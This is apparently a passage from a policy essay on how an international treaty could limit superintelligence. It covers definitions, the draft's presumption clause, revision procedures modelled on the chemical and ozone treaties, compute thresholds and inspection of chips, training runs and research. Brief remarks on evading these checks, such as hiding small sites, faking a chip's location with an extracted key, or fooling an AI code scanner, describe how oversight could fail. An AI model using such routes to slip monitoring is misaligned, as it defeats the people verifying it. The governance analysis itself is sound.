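Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in the treaty text as AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Their introduction instead defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed every scientist and strategist but wrote poor novels might meet the treaty's definition but not the introduction's.

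In the draft, "AI" means any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking actions. Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too broad and should not apply to a spellchecker. The breadth does little harm, because the rest of the definition excludes ordinary software.

The phrase "superhuman cognitive performance" limits the ban to superintelligence, which is one possible cause of disaster. A government could also put much of humanity at risk by connecting a mediocre program to its nuclear missiles, but another treaty would have to deal with that.

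The word "could" bases the definition on ability, not intention. Even a perfectly obedient system with that ability would be banned, because the drafters believe nobody can yet tell whether such a system is obedient.

"Successfully execute" is the hardest part to apply, because success depends on the world as well as the model. Better vaccines or better-guarded laboratories might stop an attack that would have worked a year earlier, and the same weights would then no longer qualify. Inspectors could also test only parts of such a plan, and would have to guess whether the whole plan would succeed.

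An inspector could not measure anything in this definition, although Scher and colleagues call it operational. A government accused of building superintelligence could always reply that its model was not capable enough to count, or that it had only intended to build something else, such as a better translator.

#### The presumption

A further clause is meant to prevent that reply. If AI development breaks the draft's limits on training and the coalition's technical body has not explicitly authorised it, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The web version on If Anyone Builds It has the same clause, except that a different agency gives the authorisation.

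Under the presumption, inspectors who find an unapproved run of 10²⁵ FLOP don't have to prove what the developer intended or what the model would have become. Intentions are private, and the ability in question would not exist until the harm was possible, but officials can count operations much sooner. The clause ties the ban on an outcome to numbers they can check, so the coalition can act while the run is still going.

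Criminal law has similar presumptions. In Singapore, a court presumes that anyone with more than two grams of pure heroin intends to sell it, but the accused can try to prove otherwise. The clause in the MIRI draft mentions no such right. The draft has a process for disputes between states, meant to reduce unnecessary "protective actions", but this is not the same as letting a developer rebut the presumption.

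The clause could catch people who are nowhere near superintelligence. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, 64 H100s reach the approval level of 10²² FLOP in less than two days. A university group could pass that level by mistake if it had to restart a failed run. A weather service might assume that the rule covered only chatbots. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein model, with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which would exceed the draft's general limit. ESM3 designs molecules and can't plan anything. Its developer could have asked for an exception, but without one the clause would treat the model like a secret superintelligence project.

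States outside the agreement are worse off. Only members may carry out supervised AI work, so a company in a non-member country cannot get authorisation for a run above the limits. Members would apply the presumption when deciding what to do about that country, even though its government never accepted it. Article I obliges members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence there.

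A revised clause could keep most of the benefit. Inspectors could order any unapproved run to stop at once, and the developer could have 30 days to show its code, data and records. If inspectors found that the run was for a weather model, the breach would be a failure to get a permit. A developer that refused to show this evidence, or had hidden its chips, would face the full presumption. Because a determined cheat could use the 30 days to finish the work elsewhere, the order to stop would have to cover the developer's other chips too.

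The presumption can also cover too little, because it applies only to runs that are both unauthorised and over the limits. Someone who found a route to superintelligence with 10²¹ FLOP would still violate Article I, but without the presumption, the coalition would have to prove what the work was for.

### Naming developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build frontier models instead of particular models or uses. The rules would apply to a company based on its own features, such as its annual spending on AI research and development.

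Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the risks come from everything a frontier company does, including how it tests models, uses them internally, guards the weights and decides which warnings to act on. They think a threshold for one training run is a poor guide to all of this and will become outdated quickly as training methods change. A rule about the company covers internal use directly, because the duties don't begin with a sale. It also spares small companies that adapt somebody else's model. Regulators already treat banks this way, supervising the institution as well as the loans it makes.

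US states have adopted part of the idea. Under California's law, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. New York's legislators originally chose a test based on spending on computation and later switched to revenue. Illinois SB 315 also has a revenue test.

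Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, and a test based on it protects start-ups and universities. But revenue has little to do with danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. By the spring of 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion. A company like that could pay for dozens of training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at 2024 prices and never have $500 million in revenue. A test based on spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover it in the first year it spent heavily.

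#### State laboratories and foreign companies

A revenue test would not cover a state laboratory, which has a budget but no customers. A government could therefore avoid reporting its most dangerous work by moving it from a company to a ministry. Spending is a better measure, but military budgets are often secret and states can hide costs. For example, a laboratory may get free electricity from a state power company and borrow engineers from a university. Prices also differ, so the same money buys more researchers in Chengdu than in San Francisco.

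International banking shows that a single list can name institutions in several countries, including state-owned ones. Each year the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, names the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. It uses several measures, including size and connections to other banks, and its list includes China's largest state-owned banks. National regulators then require the named banks to hold more capital. This works partly because the banks, unlike a weapons laboratory, publish accounts and want foreign partners to trust them.

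Ownership would also cause disputes. A developer could have its headquarters in one country, its chips in a second and its investors in a third, or split a project among several companies that each stay below the threshold. California counts affiliates' revenue to prevent such splitting, and its officials can demand records from companies that do business there. Treaty inspectors would instead need each government to trace the owners, including governments that are owners themselves.

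Drafters could replace a monetary threshold with a hardware one, naming any organisation, public or private, that controls more than a certain number of H100-equivalents. This test would apply equally to companies and armies, and would not be affected by exchange rates or free electricity. Every government would declare the organisations above the threshold on its territory, and inspectors would examine how each one develops and uses its models. Inspectors would still have to look for chips to find a laboratory that a government had not declared.

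## How a treaty's scope is changed after signature

A limit in H100-equivalents, like any other number or list, will go out of date as chips and methods improve. Treaties can provide two main ways to change it. An amendment changes the treaty's text and normally binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes a list or number through a simpler procedure that needs no new ratification. Drafters have to decide at the start which parts of the scope each procedure can change.

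### Amendment by ratification

Under most treaties, any government can propose an amendment, a conference of the parties adopts the text, and each state then ratifies it at home. In the United States this usually takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A state that doesn't ratify remains bound by the old text, so two versions of a treaty can be in force for years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to amend under its *Article XV*. Within 30 days of seeing a proposal, a third of the parties (65 of 193) must support discussing it. At a special conference, a majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against. It binds all parties, including those that abstained, 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it. A single party can therefore block an amendment by voting against it, or delay it indefinitely by voting for it and not ratifying. The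 parties have never amended the convention this way.

### The Montreal Protocol's two tracks

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It lists the chemicals and gives each group a timetable for cutting production and consumption. The parties can change the timetable by adjustment, but adding a chemical requires an amendment.

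Any party can propose an adjustment at least six months before the annual meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, even one that voted no, about six months after the official notice goes out. The parties have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a lone opponent less reason to hold out.

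At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol both adjusted and amended it. The adjustment replaced the planned 50% cut in the CFCs already listed with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two solvents, did not take effect until August 1992, and then only for the countries that had ratified it.

In a later pair of changes, the difference in speed between tightening controls on listed substances and adding new ones was much wider. In March 2007 several governments proposed phasing out HCFCs, a group of CFC substitutes already on the list, faster. The parties agreed in September to bring the final dates forward by ten years, and the adjustment took effect in May 2008, 14 months after the proposals. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of substitutes, were not on the list because they don't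 harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them in 2009. India and several Gulf states resisted formal negotiations for years, and the parties adopted the amendment only in 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda. It took effect in January 2019, nearly ten years after the first proposal, and the United States ratified it in October 2022.

The procedure explains only part of the difference, because HFCs were also a harder case than HCFCs. Some governments doubted that an ozone treaty should deal with climate. An AI treaty would face a similar dispute if its parties wanted to extend a limit on training to inference.

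The protocol also gives states a reason to ratify amendments. It restricts trade in a listed chemical with countries that have not accepted the controls on it, so a country that stays out can lose suppliers and customers.

### The Stockholm Convention's committee and opt-out

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, which break down slowly and build up in animals and people. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it lets the parties add new chemicals without the usual ratification, but only after a long scientific review.

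Any party can propose a chemical. A committee of 31 experts nominated by governments first checks it against fixed criteria. For example, half of the chemical should take more than two months to break down in water, or more than six months in soil. The committee then assesses the risk, followed by the costs and alternatives. It meets once a year, and each stage usually takes at least one meeting. If its members can't agree, two thirds of them can decide. A proposal can't be stopped just because full scientific certainty is lacking. Finally, the conference of the parties, which meets every two years, decides by consensus or, as a last resort, by a three-quarters vote.

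Any party can opt out of the controls by declaring, within a year of the official notice, that it can't accept the listing. Some countries, including China and India, chose when they joined to be bound by a new listing only if they ratify it. The parties added nine chemicals in May 2009, and the controls took effect for most countries in August 2010 but for China only in March 2014.

PFOA, a chemical used in making non-stick coatings, took five and a half years to go through every stage. The European Union proposed listing it in June 2015, the conference listed it in May 2019, and the controls took effect for most parties in December 2020.

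### The Novichok listing

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for amending its schedules of chemicals than its main text. Its general ban already covered the Novichok agent used in the March 2018 attack in Salisbury, but Chemistry World notes that listing a chemical in the schedules adds tight controls on its production.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW confirms the identity of the Salisbury poison, which no schedule lists |
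| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of chemicals |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the three countries' proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The council votes on Russia's proposal and does not adopt it |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first result and Burundi to the second |
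| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a modified proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of all parties adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect for every party |

After a party proposes a change, the OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it. The 41-member council has 90 days from the proposal to make a recommendation, and it used all 90 for the three countries' text. If no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. It takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval, so an uncontested change takes about a year.

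Russia objected on day 85 of the 90-day objection period. This delayed the addition of the two families to Schedule 1 by eight months, from about October 2019, but Russia could not block it alone, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus.

The dispute was partly about Russia's fifth group of chemicals. CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that many delegations were content with the first four groups but questioned whether the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi's objection kept Russia's proposal under consideration by sending it to the conference as well. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reports that Russia then held talks with the three other sponsors and dropped the fifth group. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, writes that this made consensus possible,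 and that delegates applauded spontaneously when both proposals were adopted.

Russia probably knew that it would lose a vote. Two days later the same conference outvoted it on the budget by 106 to 19, under the same two-thirds rule. But it got something for agreeing. Two of its four remaining groups of chemicals fell within the families that the three countries had proposed, while the other two added another Novichok agent and some carbamates, a different class of nerve agent, to the list. The bargaining made the list longer in this case, but it could instead have kept chemicals off the list, with each side protecting its own.

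The new controls took effect 600 days (about 20 months) after the proposal and 27 months after the attack. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes the OPCW's head as saying that the listing was the first update of the chemical schedules in the convention's history, which was then 22 years long.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who may refuse | Real case, from proposal to effect |
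|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, amendment | A majority of all parties with no vote against, then ratification by all who voted yes | Any party, for everyone | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | The council, or the conference by two thirds if a party objects | Nobody, but one party can force a delay | Novichok agents, 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | The parties, by two thirds if necessary | Nobody | HCFC timetable, 14 months |
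| Montreal Protocol, amendment | The parties by two thirds if necessary, then each state | Any state, for itself | HFCs, nearly 10 years |
| Stockholm Convention, listing | The conference, by three quarters if necessary | Any party, for itself | PFOA, 5½ years |

Any party can propose a change under all five procedures.

### Revision clauses in the AI drafts

Scher and colleagues expect that their thresholds will need changing. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body tests models that developers have trained within the limits, partly to find out whether the limits are too high. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster is covered, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires both the United States and China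 to agree.

The draft does not specify whether the director-general can issue the same change again on day 31. If so, the two governments' approval would mean little. If not, either government could restore the old limit by doing nothing. The two governments also appoint the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them if both agree, so a director-general who wants a second term has a reason not to surprise either government.

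The director-general can let work that seems safe exceed the general limit, but either government can veto the exemption. As written, an exemption seems to stand unless a government objects, while an emergency tightening lapses unless both governments approve it. If a council member is slow or distracted, exempted training is therefore more likely to go ahead and the old limit is more likely to return.

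The Executive Council can also amend the draft agreement's main text by consensus, without ratification by the other members. The Council must send them the proposal with an explanation, and they can suggest amendments, but the Council may ignore these. If Japan or France joined, the United States and China could change that country's obligations without its vote. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

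Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, leaves the thresholds to a conference of all the parties, which would meet in Geneva at least once a year. His draft bans development above 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft does, and requires safeguards above 10²¹. Miotti acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, but he includes no voting rule for the conference and only asks the parties to "review" the ban's threshold and "discuss possible changes". A government that opposed a lower threshold could argue that changing it requires an amendment because it is part of the treaty's text, and the draft has no amendment clause.

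Miotti also wants the parties to negotiate a new international agency, which would adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. This would give a lot of power to an agency whose members and voting rules are still unknown.

### How often a compute limit needs resetting

Suppose better methods multiply training efficiency by *g* each year, and the parties can tolerate a drift of at most a factor of *k*. After *t* years the drift is *g*ᵗ, so they must reset the limit when *t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

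| Yearly gain *g* | Reset interval if *k* = 3 | Reset interval if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 60 | 3 months | 7 months |

At the lowest of these rates, Miotti's yearly conference would be just fast enough for a tolerance of 3, if it agreed a new number every year and applied it at once. An uncontested change to the chemical schedules would also be just fast enough. The Novichok procedure would be too slow, because efficiency would grow about 6-fold during its 20 months at the lowest rate and 19-fold at the middle one. Over the five and a half years PFOA took, efficiency would grow more than 400-fold even at the lowest rate.

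By the same arithmetic, if the parties take 20 months to change a limit and expect efficiency to triple each year, they should set the limit at about one-sixth of the level they fear. The drawback is that this margin also bans runs that are still safe.

These comparisons may be too pessimistic about treaties. Scientists had to work out what PFOA does to people and animals, but an AI body that tested models continuously could have the evidence ready before anyone made a proposal. Changing one number is also simpler than describing a family of molecules. But the formula assumes steady progress, and one jump like the transformer would use up a tolerance of 3 at once.

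The MIRI draft tries to lower *g*, the yearly gain in efficiency, by restricting research. Its review conferences meet every three years, which would be often enough for a tolerance of 3 if *g* fell to about 1.44. Scher and colleagues say the conferences may have to be more frequent, and they rely mainly on the technical body for changes to the thresholds. The director-general's 30 days are short enough at any rate in the table, since efficiency would grow in that time by 9 per cent at the lowest rate and about 40 per cent at the highest, but the drift becomes serious if the two governments then fail to agree.

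Even when parties decide quickly to lower a limit, a long notice period can let developers finish runs that the new limit would prohibit. Chemical companies need the 180 days before a new listing takes effect to prepare for declarations and inspections. But an AI developer with a thousand chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so 180 days' notice would give it time for six. A treaty would need to apply new limits immediately, at least to runs that have not begun.

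### Automatic formulas and expiry dates

Drafters can avoid repeated negotiations by writing a schedule of changes into the treaty. The Kigali amendment does this for HFCs, so each cut takes effect without a further vote. Most developed countries had to cut their use by 10 per cent in 2019 and 40 per cent by 2024, and must reach 85 per cent by 2036. A compute limit could similarly start at 10²⁴ FLOP and fall by a factor of three each year, reaching 1.2 × 10²² after four years, just above the MIRI draft's monitoring level.

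But the parties would have to guess the rate. If efficiency grew 6-fold each year and the limit fell only 3-fold, the limit would be eight times too loose after three years. With those rates reversed, it would be eight times too strict. The parties could tie the formula to measured progress instead, but they would argue over the measurement, and a government with a secret, more efficient method would benefit from an official figure that was too low. A fixed schedule with a yearly chance to correct it seems safer, because the limit would keep falling even if the parties could not agree on a correction.

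An expiry date forces governments to reconsider a whole agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a term of five years for a limit on training computation. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely resume. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. None of the earlier agreements Finke surveyed, on subjects from warships to climate, specifies what must be achieved before its restrictions can end.

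A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has no necessary connection with safety. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to restart, and that the renewal would attract lobbying. A fixed term also does not stop the treaty's limits from loosening in effect as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled each year, an unchanged limit would be 243 times looser after five years.

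An expiry date also favours the party that least minds the agreement ending, since it can demand concessions for renewing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

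Drafters can instead make the exceptions expire. Under the Stockholm Convention, a country that registers an exemption for a particular use of a listed chemical normally loses it after five years unless the conference grants an extension. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, a company would have to show every few years why its large training runs for weather models still deserved an exemption.

### Who benefits from each rule

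A treaty's existing terms are hard to change when any party can veto an amendment. The Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of listed hazardous chemicals to get the importing country's consent, and its parties can add a chemical to the list only by consensus. The convention's scientific committee has recommended listing white asbestos, which causes cancer, but a handful of countries, including producers such as Russia and Kazakhstan, have blocked the listing at successive conferences since 2006.

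Blocking is even more effective against a compute limit, because a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves more each year, whereas asbestos does not become more dangerous during negotiations. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring agreement between the United States and China protects their draft from short-term pressure to relax it. The requirement does protect against proposals to raise the limit, but it also lets either government refuse to lower it, and an unchanged limit becomes looser in effect as training methods improve. The country with the best training methods would have the strongest reason to refuse, because it gets the most from each permitted operation.

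Drafters could change what happens when the two governments disagree. An emergency reduction could last a year instead of 30 days, or stay in force until both governments voted to end it. This would prevent drift, but it would let one international official stop work in both countries, and neither government seems likely to accept that today. A compromise might be a six-month term and a requirement that the director-general publish the test results behind the decision.

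Majority decisions and delegated powers avoid the veto but can bind a state without its consent. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. EU members have accepted this kind of rule-making for decades, but Americans have been more reluctant. In 2006 a US appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, were not binding law in American courts. It saw a constitutional problem in letting an international body make US law after ratification. An AI treaty would probably need an act of Congress that let American regulators adopt new thresholds as they are set.

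An opt-out like the Stockholm Convention's lets a country refuse a change without blocking it for others. This works for pollutants because each country that stops using a chemical reduces the harm, whatever its neighbours do. But if China opted out of a lower threshold for frontier training, the United States would have little reason to keep to it, and most of the benefit would disappear. Opting out would do less damage if only countries without frontier developers could do it, but the countries denied that right would hardly consider it fair.

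The same procedures can also loosen controls. In January 2019 the World Health Organization recommended removing cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 drug convention. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs agreed in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, and cannabis stayed in a less strict schedule. A majority that narrow would be alarming if the vote were on allowing a much larger training run. Drafters could let a majority lower a limit but require consensus to raise it. However, governments might then oppose a reduction they were unsure about, fearing they could never reverse it. The rule would work better if reductions expired unless the parties confirmed them.

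### What a lifecycle treaty changes instead

A treaty that covers every stage of AI has fewer numbers to update. The parties instead need to change what its general duties require, such as how a developer should assess risks, and they can do this through guidance, protocols and interpretation.

Guidance is the quickest way to change a treaty's scope because it is not binding. The Council of Europe adopted a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights and democracy in November 2024, two months after its AI convention opened for signature. It can revise the method without any parliament's approval, whereas amending the convention would require acceptance by every party. But governments can ignore the guidance.

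A protocol is a separate treaty attached to an existing one, with stricter or more detailed duties. It binds only the states that join it, as with the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to little more than research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two and a half years later. Finke argues that AI moves too fast to begin with a general agreement, and proposes starting with a limit and setting the conditions for lifting it later.

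The parties can also agree on what the existing words mean. Scher and colleagues note that governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty but have adapted it through agreements at its five-yearly review conferences. Parties to an AI convention might agree that a model counts as "made available for use" once the developer's own staff rely on it, which would bring internal use into scope. Such an agreement needs no ratification, but it usually needs consensus or something close to it, and reaching that can take longer than an amendment. The parties to the chemical treaty, for example, reached their understanding on anaesthetic gas 19 years after the Moscow theatre siege.

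## Schedules and lifecycles compared on the same hard cases

Parties can take years to revise a treaty, so its initial scope matters a good deal. Supporters of a schedule worry mainly about cheating, while supporters of a lifecycle scope worry mainly about gaps in coverage. Both arguments depend on a few premises, none of which is completely certain.

### The argument for a schedule

The argument for listing items goes like this:

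1. States accept a limit only if they can detect a rival's breach of it.
2. To detect breaches, inspectors need items they can count.
3. A dangerous AI system depends on those items.

An essay in War on the Rocks gives an example of states refusing limits they can't check. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The two countries needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Many in Washington take the same view now. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said of China in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

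The Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments will sometimes join a treaty that has no inspectors. The United States, though, had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined and cheated. States may accept limits they can't verify on weapons they don't much want, but the United States and China both want frontier AI.

The premise about counting is too strong, because people can also reveal a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. Three of them (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies) rely on people and don't require counting. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A whistleblower also needs to know what counts as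 a breach. Inspectors can check a claim that a company trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but a claim that it took too little care is open to dispute. Detection therefore needs clear rules, and a numerical threshold is the easiest kind to write.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that computation became central to policy partly because it gives a single number and because officials can inspect and license chips, and that being easy to count does not make something a good measure of danger. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the limit in the MIRI draft, which Scher helped to write.

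The best reply is that inventing a method takes fewer chips than testing it at full scale. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. A secret group with eight chips might find a good idea but be unable to tell it from ten bad ones. This reply is sound for today's methods but weakens as experiments need less computation.

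### The argument for a lifecycle scope

Supporters of a lifecycle scope argue that a treaty should cover every stage of an AI system's life, because danger can arise at any stage and because, once a treaty lists some items, people who want to avoid it will move to unlisted ones.

Danger can arise at any stage, but some stages matter much more than others, so a duty that applied equally to training, procurement and retirement would waste inspectors' time. The worst dangers arguably require a very capable model, which usually comes from a large training run. Controlling those runs would control every later stage if the treaty stopped all of them and no capable models existed already. Otherwise, somebody still has to decide how developers may test capable models, use them internally and guard them against theft.

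There is good evidence that controls push people towards uncontrolled substitutes. Nvidia redesigned its chips after each US rule, and new opioids appeared after governments controlled older ones. A list can still help if the substitute is worse. Chlorine, for example, is a much less effective weapon than a nerve agent. With AI, however, the substitutes tend to improve, because better methods make slower chips more useful and distillation makes small models more capable.

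A more serious problem for the lifecycle argument is that effort can also move to a stage the treaty covers but nobody inspects. The ban on biological weapons fully covered the Soviet programme, for example. The evidence on substitution therefore supports broad inspection as much as broad wording, and broad inspection is much harder to get.

### What inspectors could check

#### Chips

Inspectors can already visit a data centre and count its chips, though *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes such visits as invasive. A newer, less invasive method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International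 Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

These checks work on chips that inspectors already know about, but finding hidden ones is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Some of the remaining 4.5 million chips probably have traceable owners too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

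Small sites are difficult to find because they look like ordinary buildings.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What a satellite could see | Known data centres worldwide using at least this much power (2023 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | No separate estimate |
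| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. This is a single study based on public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a site could perhaps conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s is far below anything a satellite could find, so inspectors would have to track each new chip from the factory.

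#### Training runs

At a known site, inspectors can keep accounts of chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which gives it 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its operator can prove what the chips did for 700,000 of them. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, the other 20,000 chip-hours are enough for about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is well below the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ but seven times the level at which a run needs approval. Accounting for 97 per cent of the chip-hours would therefore be enough to rule out a banned run at the site that month, but not a run that needed approval.

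Inspectors must also check that the operator's records are true. They could rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both governments trust, but these would be hard to set up because each side would suspect the other of tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording a time-stamped hash of all data that enters or leaves the data centre. If inspectors ask later, the operator has to show that its declared work matches those hashes. The operator can keep the data secret until then.

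Another approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips so that large training runs become impractical. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. A link that carries a million bytes a second can carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second. But training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 across several groups would mean exchanging updates to 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one full set would take about 15 days to send. Developers are finding ways to send less, so the limit would need regular testing. It also would not restrict training inside a group, and 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months at the draft's assumed speed.

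Most of this technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development. A year later, Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around checks built into or attached to chips until researchers had made substantial progress. Inspectors can partly compensate with more physical access, if governments allow it.

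#### Models in use

A treaty that required safety tests would need proof that customers get the same model that was tested. Some chips can run a program in a sealed part of their memory, so inspectors can test a model without seeing its weights and then confirm that the same weights are in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a powerful state. They also point out that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Inspectors might therefore prove that the right model passed a test without knowing how much the test shows about the model's safety.

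To monitor how people use a model, inspectors would have to know where every copy is, which is impossible for an open-weight model.

#### Research

Research is the hardest to check. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, many of them borrowed from other fields. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. US nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978, and a treaty body could do the same at AI companies. An AI system could also scan a company's code and show inspectors only whether it contained banned research, provided nobody had found a way to fool it.

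Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, even though some people would break the law, but he calls this figure speculative. AI systems that do the research are easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists, but watching them constantly also raises fewer objections than watching people.

#### What inspectors would learn

Verification also reveals secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this makes arms control rare, because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work, and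 how a leading company organises its training. A rival could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

States have accepted comparable risks before. Baker notes that nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Unlike a list of locations, though, training code could help a rival build better technology. A count of chips reveals much less than a review of research or safety tests, so a lifecycle scope with serious inspections at every stage would be the most revealing design.

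### Three model clauses

The following invented clauses make the choice more concrete. The schedule clause uses numbers from the MIRI draft:

> No party shall permit any activity in the Schedule without authorisation. The Schedule comprises (a) a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP; (b) further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP; (c) a group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility.

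The lifecycle clause resembles the Council of Europe's convention, but it applies to everyone and does not exempt research:

> Each party shall ensure that anyone who designs, trains, tests, supplies, uses or retires an AI system assesses the risk of serious harm to others and takes appropriate measures to prevent it.

The combined clause puts the schedule inside a general prohibition, as the chemical weapons treaty does:

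> No party shall permit any activity with an AI system that creates a grave risk to others, whatever the method, hardware or stage. Activities in the Schedule also require authorisation and routine inspection. A party with evidence of a grave risk elsewhere may demand an inspection.

The chemical treaty's general-purpose criterion depends on how someone intends to use a chemical. The combined clause depends on risk instead, because an AI system can cause harm that nobody intended. Intentions are also a poor basis for an agreement between rivals. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping their companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes that promise as short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusted the other to judge intent. The two governments would argue about "grave risk" too,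 but inspectors could at least test what a system can do.

### Five cases

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies distillation, fine-tuning and inference as gaps in compute thresholds. The table adds two cases, a new method that needs little computation and an unreleased system that harms outsiders.

| Case | Schedule clause | Lifecycle clause | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|
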